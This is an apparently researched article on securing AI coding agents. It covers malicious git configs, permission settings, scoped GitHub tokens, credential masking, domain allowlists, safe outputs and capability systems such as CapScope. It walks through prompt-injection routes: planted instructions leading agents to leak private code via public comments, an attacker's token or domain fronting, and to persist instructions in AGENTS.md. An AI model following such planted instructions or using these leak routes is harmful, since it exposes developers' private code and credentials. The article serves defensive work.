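On September 1, 2026, Manifold Security published eight flaws that let a repository run a program on the developer's machine through seven command-line agents. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports that in Claude Code and Hermes Agent, the program ran before the developer accepted the trust prompt. In Qwen Code it ran before the developer had signed in, and in Grok Build it ran on the first keystroke.

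The cause was an ordinary git feature that lets a repository's own configuration name a helper program for finding changed files. An agent typically runs git in the background to find the current branch and the changed files. The agents left this setting in place, so git ran whatever program the repository named, outside the agent's sandbox, with the user's privileges and without the model's involvement.

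An ordinary clone doesn't copy the source repository's git configuration, according to OpenAI's description of the Codex flaw in Debian's *CVE-2026-19592*. To exploit the flaw, an attacker therefore had to deliver the project with its `.git` folder intact, for example in a zip file. In *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it*, Heaton (2026) found no reports of real attacks as of September 9.

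An attacker could exploit a related flaw in Cursor's command-line agent through a cloned repository. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that the repository's commands ran before the trust prompt, and outside the sandbox even when the user had turned it on. Three days after Manifold reported the flaw, Cursor stopped commands from running before the prompt, but it published no advisory.

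The eight flaws from September had this status when Manifold retested them on the day of publication:

| Agent | Status on September 1, 2026 |
|---|---|
| goose | Fixed in version 1.44.0 |
| Codex CLI | Fixed in version 0.131.0 |
| Cursor | Fixed |
| Claude Code | Main flaw fixed by version 2.1.196; a second one, in its cloud review command, still open in 2.1.252 |
| Hermes Agent, Qwen Code, Grok Build | Still open |

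VS Code had fixed the same vulnerability in 2021 by running no git operations until the user trusts the workspace. paddo (2026) points out in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* that Claude Code instead removes dangerous git settings each time it calls git, so every new feature that calls git must remove them too. The cloud review command was added after an earlier fix and did not remove all of these settings.

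Waiting to run git until the user trusts the project is a better fix than removing risky git settings, because it also covers settings that nobody has yet thought to remove. It still needs a test that runs with every release, because a later version can undo the fix. Claude Code 2.0.34 moved the git check to after the trust prompt in November 2025, but Manifold found the check running before the prompt again in a version from June 2026.

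Developers can reduce the risk by updating their agents, cloning projects where possible, and reading `.git/config` before opening a project that arrived as files. Turning off the helper in git's global settings, which Heaton also suggests, is not enough because a repository's own setting overrides the global one.

### Narrowing but not widening

A project may narrow the developer's permissions but not widen them, a rule that covers most of these cases. If *U* is the set of actions the developer's settings allow and *P* is the set the project's settings allow, the session may perform only the actions in both, *U* ∩ *P*. Parser's settings could then forbid edits to its release scripts, but they could not grant access to deploy.

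Claude Code follows this rule for some settings but not others, according to Anthropic:

| Setting in a repository's files | Result | Follows the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| A deny or ask rule | Applies at once | Yes |
| Turning off file isolation in the sandbox | Ignored | Yes |
| Authorizing the release of a masked credential, which commands see only as a placeholder | Ignored | Yes |
| Starting in `bypassPermissions` mode | Ignored since version 2.1.257 | Yes |
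| Allowing retries outside the sandbox when the developer's user settings forbid them | Ignored since version 2.1.285 | Yes |
| An allow rule or an extra directory | Applies after trust | Only if trusting the folder counts as approving it |
| A list of commands to run outside the sandbox | Applies, unless stricter settings block it | No |
| Automatic approval of sandboxed commands | Applies, unless the organization sets the value | No |

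Version 2.1.285 fixed one such gap. When a setting appears in both the project's settings and the developer's user settings, Claude Code normally uses the project's value. This suits preferences, such as whether to show tips while the agent works. But it also applied to `allowUnsandboxedCommands`, so a project's `true` overrode the developer's `false`. Working in the parser project could therefore turn retries outside the sandbox back on for a developer who had turned them off. Turning off that setting is reliable only from version 2.1.285 on.

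The list of commands that run outside the sandbox is the more serious of the two remaining gaps. If parser's list includes a script inside the project, the agent can edit the script and then run it with the developer's full access, provided the usual permission checks allow the run.

The developer can close this gap by starting Claude Code with the sandbox turned on and using the `--settings` option to forbid retries. Claude Code then ignores repository settings that loosen the sandbox. Setting the same value in the developer's user settings doesn't have this effect. According to Anthropic, the `/permissions` command lists each permission rule with the file it came from, so the developer can use it to see which rules the parser project has added.

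### Protecting the settings files

The rule also fails if an agent can edit the files that define *U*. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed a Codex flaw that let an agent following a malicious repository's instructions use a git command to write files without first asking for approval. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591*, the command could change Codex's configuration if the sandbox permitted the write. Codex could later load the changed file and start the attacker's MCP server with the user's privileges. The default file limits on macOS and Linux could prevent this, so the damage depended on whether the configuration was in a writable location.

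Claude Code's sandbox protects such files even inside folders where commands can otherwise write. The protected files include:

- Claude Code's settings, skills, hooks and MCP server list, in the project and in the folders above it
- shell startup files, editor settings, and git's hooks and configuration, in the project
- most of Claude Code's own folder in the developer's home directory

An allow rule can't exempt any of these paths. Only turning off file isolation removes the protection, which is a good reason not to let repositories do that.

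The protection can interfere with normal work. If a merge updates a file in parser's skills folder, git fails because it cannot replace the old copy. The agent may then ask to run the merge outside the sandbox. The developer should read the changes and then run the merge in a separate terminal, so that the agent never needs permission to leave the sandbox.

Anthropic's list does not include CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md in the project folder. A parser session that reads a planted instruction could therefore copy it into one of these instruction files, and later sessions would load it. The developer can add a rule that denies edits to both files, and remove the rule when an instruction needs changing.

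### Testing whether a rule needs its permissions

Write protection doesn't help if a maintainer accepts a change that contains a malicious instruction. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for this, which checks whether an agent can still complete its task without the access that an instruction calls for.

In an example of how Aletheia works, a developer asks an agent to rename a function in a shopping-cart program. The project's rule file also contains an instruction to upload an archive to another computer. A language model translates that instruction into three permissions: reading the archive, running the transfer program, and connecting to the other computer. Aletheia runs the task once with all three permissions and then three more times, leaving out a different one each time, so *n* permissions require *n* + 1 runs.

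The runs differ only in their sandbox. Each starts from the same copy of the project, with the rule file unchanged, so the agent still reads the upload instruction. If the renamed function passes its tests when the agent cannot connect to the other computer, the task did not need that connection, and Aletheia flags the rule file as suspicious.

Let *A*(*C*) be the set of actions possible with all the permissions, and *A*(*C*⁻ᵖ) the set after removing permission *p*. Aletheia calls *p* unnecessary if the agent passes the tests both with and without *p*, and *A*(*C*⁻ᵖ) is strictly smaller than *A*(*C*). The last condition matters when permissions overlap. If the agent may still read a whole folder, removing its permission to read one file there doesn't change what it can do, so a successful run doesn't show whether it needed to read that file.

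Shi and colleagues tested 314 rule files containing attacks and 85 harmless ones, most of them from real GitHub repositories. Aletheia flagged all 314 attacks and three of the harmless files, or 3.5%. Checking a harmless file took about 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average.

These results come from one model, GPT-5.5, and one task, renaming a function. That task needs no network access or credentials, so an instruction to upload files stands out. A task that needs both would be a harder test. False alarms could also be more common elsewhere, because even a harmless instruction to publish documentation is unnecessary for renaming a function. Shi and colleagues say that a flag shows excess access for the tested task but does not prove malicious intent.

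Aletheia also can't detect an instruction that misuses access the task needs. To fix the bug, the agent has to read billing and write to parser. An instruction to copy billing's code into a parser test would need only those two permissions. Removing either one would make the task fail, so Aletheia would not flag anything.

A team also cannot remove every flagged permission at once, because an agent with two editing tools can finish the task with either one removed, but not with both removed. The test works best as a check on proposed changes to rule files, using several typical tasks from the project. A reviewer can then look at each flagged permission.

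### What teams lose

Teams commit these files so that everyone works under the same rules. Anthropic recommends committing `.claude/settings.json` so that everyone who clones the repository gets the same permissions, hooks and plugins. If a project could never grant anything, each developer on billing would have to approve the test command and install the formatting hook. New colleagues would also see many prompts for routine actions.

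This drawback is hardest to justify in billing, where the people who can edit the settings can already change code that their colleagues run. Developers there can reasonably trust the folder and share allow rules for commands that stay in the sandbox. Hooks and MCP servers still need a separate review because they run with more access than the tests do.

Parser accepts changes from outsiders, so its maintainers should commit only advice, deny rules and ask rules. Each maintainer can put allow rules in `.claude/settings.local.json`, which Claude Code keeps out of git when it creates the file. Setting this up takes a few minutes in each clone, but a merged pull request then cannot give the agent new permissions.

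For the deploy project, the company should put the rules in its managed settings, which no repository or developer can override, and let the repository supply only advice and further restrictions. The few people who run production would then have to wait for an administrator to change a shared allow rule. That delay is acceptable because a mistaken permission there could affect production immediately.

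## Limiting credentials and outgoing channels

For the bug fix, the developer sets up a temporary virtual machine with clones of parser and billing but not deploy. If that machine holds a GitHub token that can read deploy, the agent can still download the production settings.

A network limit may not stop this either, since the request goes to the same host the agent uses for parser.

### GitHub's credentials compared

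Personal tokens act for the person who created them. A GitHub App is a program with its own identity, which an organization installs on some or all of its repositories, and an installation token lets that program act there. For each automated job, GitHub creates a workflow token called `GITHUB_TOKEN`. A deploy key is an SSH key that belongs to a repository instead of a person. GitHub documents how long each credential lasts and who can revoke it:

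| Credential | What it opens | How long it lasts | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic personal token | Every repository its owner can reach | No limit unless the owner sets a date | Its owner, or anyone who has the token's value |
| Fine-grained personal token | Chosen repositories of one user or organization | Up to a year, or no limit | Its owner, an organization owner, or anyone who has the value |
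| App installation token | Chosen repositories, or all those where the app is installed | One hour | The app's owner; an organization owner can uninstall the app |
| Workflow token | The repository that contains the workflow | Until the job ends, at most six hours on GitHub's machines | Nobody, but it expires with the job |
| Deploy key | One repository | No limit | An administrator of the repository |

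A classic GitHub token is the worst choice for an agent. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, it gives access to every repository in the organizations its owner can access, along with the owner's personal repositories. The owner can limit the kinds of action it allows but can't restrict it to individual repositories, so one token would cover the parser, billing and deploy repositories. Organization owners can't see individual classic tokens, but they can ban all classic tokens.

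Some work still requires a classic token. Developers can't yet use fine-grained tokens to contribute to a public repository where they aren't members, or to any repository where they are outside collaborators. If a contractor works on billing as an outside collaborator, a classic token that lets the agent push there also gives it access to everything else the contractor can reach. It is safer to give the agent no token and have the contractor push the finished work.

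A fine-grained token for the billing project cannot access the deploy project's repository, but it can read every public repository on GitHub, including the parser project's. Limiting a token to chosen repositories therefore keeps other projects' private data out of a session, but the agent can still read text written by strangers. GitHub also limits each user to 50 fine-grained tokens. A developer with 27 projects who wanted separate read and write tokens for each would need 54.

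Installation tokens are short-lived, and the program that requests one can limit it to specific repositories and permissions. If the request names no repositories, GitHub explains, the token can access every repository where the organization installed the app. If it names no permissions, the token gets all the permissions the app has. The program signs its requests with the app's private key, which needs more protection than any of these tokens because whoever holds it can keep creating new ones. The key should stay outside every agent session, and deployment should have its own app.

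For an automated job in a single repository, the workflow token is the simplest choice. According to GitHub, actions taken with it normally don't start other workflows. If a planted instruction led an agent to push harmful code to parser with this token, the push would not start the workflows that usually follow, whereas a push with a personal token could.

A deploy key opens a single repository and is read-only by default, but GitHub's *Managing deploy keys* notes that it never expires and keeps working after the person who created it loses access. A key with write access can do whatever an administrator can. After a serious breach, the owners of a large company's GitHub account can cancel its users' credentials in bulk, but not deploy keys, which someone has to find and delete separately.

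Personal tokens are easier to revoke once someone notices a leak. According to GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation*, anyone who finds a leaked token can have it revoked without logging in. GitHub also revokes a token automatically if someone pushes it to a public repository. However, when an organization owner revokes a fine-grained token, any SSH keys created with it continue to work. An agent's token should therefore never have permission to create keys.

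### The token plan

Each kind of session gets its own credential, or none:

| Session | Credential | Access | Who publishes the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on parser | App installation token | parser: read issues, write code and pull requests | The agent, after the developer approves the push |
| Automated replies to parser's issues | Workflow token | parser: read only | A separate job |
| Work on billing | App installation token | billing: write code and pull requests | The agent, after the developer approves the push |
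| Work on deploy | Installation token from a separate app | deploy: read code | A person |
| The bug fix in parser and billing | None | The clones on the temporary machine | The developer |

The bug fix needs no token because the developer can clone both repositories and save the issue's text before the session starts. A single token for both would be too broad because a token has the same permissions in all its repositories, so one that could push to parser could also push to billing, which the session only needs to read. Two separate tokens would fix that but would still let the session read private code and publish it in parser.

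A developer who can't set up a GitHub App can use fine-grained tokens with the same access and an expiry date one day away.

A new token doesn't replace credentials that are already on the machine. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read credential files, and Anthropic supplies no built-in list of files to block. If the developer has logged in to GitHub's command-line program, a parser session may be able to use that login instead of the narrow token. The developer should use the sandbox's credential setting to deny access to the program's stored login, the SSH folder and any cloud credentials. The setting can also remove named environment variables, such as `GITHUB_TOKEN`, before each command runs. It covers only sandboxed shell commands, so the file tools need a matching permission rule.

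GitHub Agentic Workflows has a similar problem. When a workflow doesn't specify a token for its GitHub tools, the program checks a list of repository secret names in order and uses the first secret it finds. GitHub's February 2026 documentation lists `GH_AW_GITHUB_TOKEN` as one of those names. Suppose the developer saves a token for billing under that name so that one parser workflow can read billing. Every other parser workflow that doesn't specify a token would then use it too, including one that answers strangers' issues. The developer can avoid this by saving the token under a name that isn't on the list and referring to it only in the workflow that needs it. A workflow's filters can also help, but only by narrowing what the token allows.

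### Using a credential without seeing it

If an attacker gets a copy of a token, they can use it from anywhere until it expires or someone revokes it. Masking prevents this by keeping the token's value away from the agent's commands. Suppose the developer masks the parser token in Claude Code and names `api.github.com` as the only host that may receive it. A request then works as follows:

1. Claude Code gives the sandboxed command a placeholder instead of the token.
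2. The command sends a request to GitHub that contains the placeholder.
3. The proxy outside the sandbox decrypts the request and checks which host it is for.
4. The host is on the token's list, so the proxy swaps in the real token, encrypts the request again and sends it to GitHub.

If a planted instruction leads the agent to send the placeholder to another server, the attacker receives a string that GitHub won't accept.

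Each masked credential should name the hosts that may receive it, though this list is easy to leave out. Without it, the proxy inserts the real token in requests to every host on the sandbox's allowlist. If the developer has allowed a package registry, a command could then send the registry a working GitHub token.

Masking also requires the developer to turn on traffic decryption in the proxy. Otherwise, the placeholder reaches GitHub unchanged and the login fails, but the token stays hidden. To mask part of a file, the developer writes a pattern that marks the secret. If the pattern matches nothing, commands on Linux can by default read the real file, including the secret. Setting `onExtractNoMatch` to `deny` blocks the file instead. On macOS, Claude Code normally blocks the whole masked file, so a tool that logs in with that file doesn't work in the sandbox.

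GitHub's command-line program can also fail inside the macOS sandbox because it rejects the certificate for the connection. Anthropic's documentation suggests running it outside the sandbox, where it has the developer's full access and stored login. That would undo the masking for the program an agent is most likely to use on GitHub. On a Mac, running the whole agent in a Linux container or virtual machine is safer.

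Swapping a string doesn't work for every service. A request to Amazon's cloud contains a signature calculated from the secret key, not the key itself, so Claude Code's proxy signs the request again with the real key. It can't re-sign some requests, such as streaming uploads, and those fail.

GitHub Agentic Workflows also keeps credentials away from the agent. In the design GitHub describes, a proxy holds the token for the model provider, and a separate gateway holds the tokens for MCP servers.

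None of these arrangements prevents misuse of a credential on the hosts where it works. Suppose the masked token can also read billing. A planted instruction could lead the agent to request billing's code from `api.github.com`, and the proxy would insert the real token because the request comes from the right session and goes to the right host. GitHub similarly warns that its model proxy does not authenticate callers inside the agent's container, so any code running there may be able to use the model connection.

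Masking limits how long an attacker can use a token. A stolen token works until it expires or someone revokes it, whereas a masked one is useful to the attacker only while the agent is running and following their instructions. The token's permissions determine what the attacker can do during that time, so a masked token still needs narrow permissions.

### A web request through a domain allowlist

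An allowlist limits where a session can send data. Suppose billing's tests need a package, and the developer has allowed the registry `pypi.org`. The request goes through the sandbox's proxy:

1. The command asks the proxy to connect it to `pypi.org`.
2. The proxy compares that name with the allowed and denied domains.
3. The proxy looks up the address. It refuses if the name leads only back to the developer's machine or to certain local addresses, such as the one where cloud servers can get credentials.
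4. The proxy opens the connection, and the command and the registry exchange encrypted data through it.

By default, the proxy doesn't decrypt the data passing through it. It can block hosts that aren't on the list, but on an allowed host it can't distinguish a download from an upload or public code from private code. It also relies on the name the command gave to identify the host. Many sites share servers, and Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to name an allowed site and then reach a different one behind the same server, a technique called domain fronting.

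Code-hosting sites are the clearest example of this problem. The developer allows `github.com` and `api.github.com` so that the agent can read issues and push changes. The agent can use those hosts to download the parser project, but also to comment on a public parser issue. If the session contains code from the billing project and the agent has a token that can comment, a planted instruction can lead it to publish that code in a comment, without connecting to an unfamiliar server.

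Taking away the permission to comment closes that route, but the attacker could still include a token for their own GitHub account in the planted text. The agent could then use that token to send billing's code to a repository the attacker owns. GitHub would accept the upload because the attacker's token allows it, regardless of the limits on the developer's token, and the allowlist would permit the connection because the host is the same.

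For the bug fix, the developer should therefore leave GitHub off the allowlist, which is practical because the clones and the issue's text are already on the machine. The developer should also check whether an outsider could read anything the session sends to each of the other hosts. Package registries accept uploads as well as downloads, so it is best to install billing's and parser's packages before the session and then close those connections too.

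If a session must have access to a code-hosting site, a stricter proxy can decrypt requests and check which repository they concern. Claude Code lets the developer supply such a proxy, but Claude Code's domain lists and prompts then stop applying to traffic that goes through it, so the proxy has to do all the filtering. Claude Code can also decrypt requests itself to swap credentials for masking, but it doesn't check their content for private data, so this can't replace a stricter proxy.

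Allowlists can also grow without the developer noticing. When a command needs a new host, the developer can choose "Yes, and don't ask again", which normally saves the host for that project. But if the developer or an administrator has locked the sandbox so that repository settings can't loosen it, Claude Code saves the host in the developer's user settings, where it applies to every project. Sessions on billing and deploy could then reach a host the developer approved while working on parser. It is safer to choose plain "Yes", which lasts only for the session, and to review the saved list from time to time.

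Claude Code's own tool for fetching web pages runs outside the sandbox and follows permission rules instead of the allowlist. A rule that lets it fetch from a site also opens that site to sandboxed commands, which can then upload data there. In `bypassPermissions` mode, commands can reach hosts that aren't on the allowlist unless the developer has turned on `strictAllowlist`.

### Safe outputs

Some agents have to publish, such as one that replies to parser's issues. An allowlist can't help much there, because the agent's job is to comment publicly. Safe outputs in GitHub Agentic Workflows limit such an agent by letting it propose an action that a separate step carries out. Rojas reports that GitHub Agentic Workflows is available on GitHub's Free, Team and Enterprise plans.

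Suppose a stranger opens an issue in parser and a workflow starts an agent to answer it. The agent's job has read-only access. When the agent calls the comment tool, GitHub stores the proposed text and returns an identifier, but posts nothing. After the agent finishes, a second job checks the text. If it passes, a third job posts the comment. That job can write to issues but cannot change code.

The agent never holds a credential that can write, and any change it proposes is made after it has stopped running. A planted instruction can influence the text of the proposal but can't get the agent to skip the checks. InfoQ noted that this protection doesn't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs.

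The owner sets limits for each kind of write. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* documents several types:

| Type of limit | Example for parser | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Comments only | The agent can't propose a pull request |
| Number | One comment per run, the default | A flood of comments |
| Target item | Only the issue that started the run | Comments on other issues |
| Target repository | Only parser | Writes to billing or deploy |
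| Required label or title | Only issues labeled "bot" | Replies where maintainers don't want them |
| Content | At most 50 links per comment, the default | Link spam |
| Blocked labels | No label that starts with `~` | Labels that set off other workflows |

Limiting which labels an agent can add matters because, if a label starts a workflow with more access, an agent that can add any label can start that workflow. GitHub checks blocked patterns before allowed ones, so a blocked label stays blocked even if a broader rule permits it.

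A workflow without a safe outputs section can still create one issue per run by default, and in a public repository that issue is public. An owner who wants an agent only to read has to set `create-issue` to false. Despite the word "safe", GitHub may publish text without human review, depending on the configuration, and an experimental option automatically merges pull requests once they meet the owner's conditions.

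### Why a permitted comment can still carry private data

If the workflow that answers parser's issues can also read billing, a planted instruction could lead the agent to include billing's code in its reply. The proposed reply is one comment on the right issue in the right repository, so it meets every limit on operation, number and target. Allowing only one output does little to restrict data, because a single issue created through safe outputs can contain up to 65,000 characters, or about 1,600 lines of code at 40 characters each.

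One of the two kinds of check on the text itself uses fixed rules to remove secrets and unwanted links. It can recognize access tokens because they follow known patterns, but it can't distinguish billing's source code from other code. The link filter replaces addresses on untrusted sites but always allows links to `github.com`. It makes sending data through a link harder, but the comment's text can still contain the private code.

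The second check runs in the separate checking job. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, it looks for planted instructions, leaked secrets and malicious code changes. By default, the job runs the same kind of model as the agent, prompted to look for threats. The job has no write access and returns only a pass or a fail. A fail ends the workflow before anything is published.

Running this check separately is useful because the checking model doesn't inherit the agent's whole conversation. It receives only the proposed comment, any code changes and the workflow's original prompt. But it can't access the live repositories, so it may be unable to detect that a function in the comment came from billing and not from parser. It is also a language model reading text that an attacker may have influenced. A scan of the proposed output did not stop the leak that Levi demonstrated in GitLost.

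Owners can add their own checks to this job, including ordinary scanning programs. If a parser workflow had to read billing, one check could search the proposed comment for lines that also appear in billing's code. It would catch direct copies but not a description of how billing calculates its prices, which could be just as sensitive.

Keeping private data away from any agent that publishes is more reliable. If the agent that answers parser's issues has only the workflow token, it can't read the billing or deploy projects. A planted instruction could still make it post something false or embarrassing, but not code from those projects.

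## Narrowing permissions to one task and to each sub-agent

Sandboxes and tokens limit a whole session, but a coding agent can also divide a task among sub-agents. One agent, the orchestrator, plans the work and starts the sub-agents, each with its own context. A sub-agent that only runs parser's tests doesn't need to edit code. If it has no permission to edit, an instruction planted in the test output can't make it use editing tools to change a file.

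CapScope, the system that Bouras and colleagues present in *Authority Is Not a String*, gives each sub-agent its own permissions. They added CapScope to Pi without changing Pi's own code. It needs a harness that can block a tool call before it runs and keep a separate store of permissions for each agent.

### What a capability contains

A capability in CapScope is a pair (*e*, *φ*), where *e* is a type of effect (read, write or execute) and *φ* is a test on a tool call's arguments. The capability covers a call if the call has effect *e* and its arguments pass *φ*. For example, a capability to write in `src/` covers an edit to `src/dates.py` but not an edit to the README.

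The test compares file paths for reading and writing. CapScope first resolves links and any `..` in the path, so `src/../README.md` doesn't count as a file in `src/`. CapScope splits a compound command into its parts and checks the program and arguments of each, so permission to run `pytest` doesn't cover a second command joined to it with `&&`.

The harness keeps these capabilities outside the model's context, where the model can't read or change them. CapScope is weaker than Hardy's proposal, in which each request carries its own grant, because the model still only names a file and the harness looks for any capability that covers it. An agent that can write anywhere in `src/` can therefore still be a confused deputy within that folder.

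### From the request to a tool call

Three rules, called Mint, Derive and Invoke, control how agents get and use capabilities.

Mint creates them at the start of the task. In a separate call, a language model receives the developer's request and the project's file names, but not the files' contents, and predicts what the whole task will need. Ordinary code checks this prediction and turns it into a ceiling that no agent in the task can exceed. The orchestrator also gets its own store, which can be read-only even if the ceiling includes writing. Agents open files and run commands only after this, so text planted in a file comes too late to change the ceiling.

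Derive applies when the orchestrator delegates work. Its model requests capabilities for the sub-agent, and the harness keeps only those that fall within the ceiling. A capability (*e*, *φ*′) falls within (*e*, *φ*) if every call that passes the first test also passes the second:

∀*a*: *φ*′(*a*) ⇒ *φ*(*a*)

Permission to write `src/dates.py` falls within permission to write in `src/`, but not the other way round. CapScope drops a request that is too broad instead of trimming it to fit. A sub-agent that delegates further can pass on only the permissions it has.

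Invoke checks every tool call against the store of the agent that made it. If no capability covers the call, the harness blocks it and sends the model a refusal.

Together, the rules mean that every permitted tool call traces back to a capability created by Mint. A planted instruction can still influence what an agent asks for and which permissions the orchestrator requests for a sub-agent, but it can't grant permissions beyond those capabilities. A user may approve an extra capability during the run, which counts as a new Mint.

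### A test runner that cannot write

Bouras and colleagues illustrate the rules with the forged signing key example, in which a developer asks for a fix to a login module's failing tests. The ceiling allows agents to read the whole project, write in `src/`, and run `pytest` and a type checker. The orchestrator starts a test runner that can only read `tests/` and run `pytest`, and gives write access to a different sub-agent, the patcher.

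The test output contains a planted instruction to replace the signing key in a source file. The result depends on how the harness assigns permissions:

| The test runner's action | One deny list for every task | One policy for this task | CapScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a test file | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Runs `pytest` and reads the output | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Tries to replace the key in `src/` | Allowed, because no rule names the file | Allowed, because the patcher needs to write there | Blocked, because the test runner has no write capability |

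A single policy for the task has to grant every permission that any of its agents needs, so it can't block the test runner from writing in `src/` without also blocking the patcher.

The blocked test runner may still report the requested edit to the orchestrator, which could pass it to the patcher, and the patcher has permission to make the edit. CapScope therefore puts another decision between the planted instruction and the file, but a model still makes that decision.

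### The trial

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug and a failing test. The bugs included an off-by-one error in a date range and a discount applied in the wrong case. The planted text asked for an action, such as running a utility in the project, that might be normal in other maintenance work but wasn't needed for the repair. Each such action left a marker on the disk, so the researchers didn't have to rely on the agent's account of whether it had happened.

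The text appeared in five places: the README, AGENTS.md, a skill file, a source comment and the test output. All four conditions used the same orchestrator, test runner, patcher and verifier, running on the model qwen3.5-flash. With three repeats, there were 4 × 5 × 5 × 3 = 300 runs, or 75 per condition.

| Condition | Planted action ran | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
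| Static deny list | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The deny list made almost no difference because it blocked familiar dangers such as `sudo` and access to SSH keys, while the planted actions were ordinary work inside the project. The task-wide policy is a fairer comparison because it was also based on the request, before any agent had read the planted text. Giving each agent its own permissions reduced successful attacks from 33 to 3 without reducing the number of completed repairs.

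The model attempted the planted action in 34 of the 75 runs, and CapScope blocked it in all but three of those 34. CapScope did not make the model better at recognizing attacks.

Those three attacks all came from the 15 runs that used AGENTS.md as the route. The task-wide policy let through 11 of 15 attacks by the same route, 7 each through the README and the skill file, and 4 each through source comments and test output. The harness automatically gives AGENTS.md to the orchestrator, which assigns permissions. Bouras and colleagues attribute the remaining attacks to grants that were wider than the subtask needed, or to planted text that influenced which permissions a sub-agent received.

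Only two of CapScope's seven failed repairs resulted from a ceiling that was too narrow, because Mint had left out permission to edit the source. In two others, the test runner found the right fix but the orchestrator never passed it to the patcher. The last three ended with passing tests but ran out of time, which counted as failure.

The extra time is a bigger drawback. Five CapScope runs reached the 900-second limit. Without them, the mean would still be about 274 seconds, compared with 194 for a task-wide policy. Part of the delay came from the model repeating blocked calls, which happened in 27 of the 34 runs where it attempted the planted action. A developer watching the session could have stopped those attempts early.

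### Limits of the result

The test was narrow, covering only five small Python repairs and one model. Each combination was repeated three times, so small differences such as 70 repairs against 68 mean little. Large refactors and dependency upgrades need more permissions, which gives Mint more chances to omit one. However, *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents under increasingly strict policies and found that performance did not fall uniformly, so stricter limits may not always make agents less effective.

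A separate test suggests that predicting which permissions a task needs is difficult. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) had models choose from 15 permissions for each of 100 office tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 granted at least one unnecessary permission on 42% of tasks and left out a necessary one on 11%. A much smaller model trained for the purpose granted an unnecessary permission on 23% and left out a necessary one on 21%. No setting of either model met the standard Noyan had set in advance for real use. Permissions for coding tasks may be easier or harder to predict, but a developer should still review the permission ceiling before the task starts.

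CapScope also doesn't stop an agent from copying confidential text from a file it can read into one it can write to. Agents in the trial could read the whole repository by default, and an agent with permission to run commands can use `grep` to search outside its assigned folders. A sandbox still has to limit such searches and the project code that `pytest` runs.

The trial also used only one repository, so it didn't test whether CapScope can stop an instruction planted in one project from affecting another.

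### An untested extension to parser and billing

The same rules could apply to the developer's bug fix, although nobody has tested this extension of CapScope. The temporary virtual machine has clones of parser and billing. The ceiling covers only those two folders, so no sub-agent can get a capability for deploy.

| Agent | Can read | Can write | Can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The request and the sub-agents' reports | Nothing | Nothing |
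| Issue reader | The saved issue and parser | Nothing | Nothing |
| Parser patcher | parser | parser's source and tests | Nothing |
| Parser test runner | parser | Nothing | parser's tests |
| Billing patcher | billing and parser's changed files | billing's source | Nothing |
| Billing test runner | Both projects | Nothing | billing's tests |

If the issue contains an instruction to copy billing's code into a parser test, no agent can complete the leak alone. The issue reader can't open billing or write anything, the parser patcher can write the test but can't open billing, and the billing patcher can open billing but can't write the test.

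Private code could still reach the parser patcher if the billing patcher quotes it in its report and the orchestrator copies the quote into a new subtask. The harness can prevent this by running all the parser work first and refusing to start another parser agent once the billing work begins.

The plan also needs three changes to CapScope:

- **Reading.** CapScope adds read access to the repository when a sub-agent's request omits it. The harness must turn this off, or the parser patcher could receive access to billing.
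- **Commands.** A capability for `pytest` also covers `pytest ../billing`, because the command starts with a permitted program. Each sub-agent therefore needs its own sandbox, which contains only the folders in its row.
- **File names.** Mint reads the names of parser's files, and a contributor could plant an instruction in one. Bouras and colleagues left this route out of their trial. The developer can avoid it by writing the ceiling by hand, since the task involves only a few folders.

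The orchestrator also shouldn't load parser's AGENTS.md, given that all three successful attacks in the trial came through that file.

### Ending a permission with its subtask

CapScope limits which agent has a permission, but an agent may keep a permission longer than necessary. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) addresses this with Portico, a system for coding agents. For each task, someone writes a contract listing the files available at the start, the files the agent may request later, and the events that end each temporary permission. These events, such as a passing test run, must come from the harness or a person. The model can't extend a permission by saying it is still working.

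In 37 tasks that often needed files outside the initial set, agents limited to that set succeeded in 21% of runs. Agents that could request the additional files in the contract succeeded in 87%, and those with broad access from the start succeeded in 97%. In another test, agents tried to reread a file after the permission had ended. Portico blocked all ten attempts, while an otherwise identical system whose permissions didn't expire allowed all ten.

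Expiry can also interrupt legitimate work. In an additional test on real repositories, Portico completed 31 of 42 runs, while the version without expiry completed all 42. Some contracts ended a permission too early or gave the agent no way to renew it. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long the contracts took to write.

For the bug fix, the harness could grant write access to billing when parser's tests pass and revoke it when billing's tests pass. The parser patcher can edit parser's tests, so a pass is only weak evidence that its work is sound. Passing tests are a convenient trigger for changing permissions, but they don't replace a review.

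A permission can also limit how many times the agent uses it. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) gives each capability a lifetime and a number of uses, and neither can increase when an agent passes the capability on. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 on two benchmarks of tool-using agents, but the researchers wrote policies for the benchmarks' own tools and ran each test only once.

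### Progent: a policy that can change during the run

CapScope fixes its permission ceiling before any agent reads a file, which is a problem if the task turns out to need something unexpected. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy change as the agent learns more. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids a tool under conditions on the tool's arguments. Forbid rules take precedence, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

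A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of available tools. After each tool call, an update goes through these steps:

1. The model decides whether the call could require a policy change, without seeing its result.
2. If so, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
3. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, compares the two policies.
4. If the new policy allows nothing that the old one blocked, Progent applies it. Otherwise, the change needs approval.

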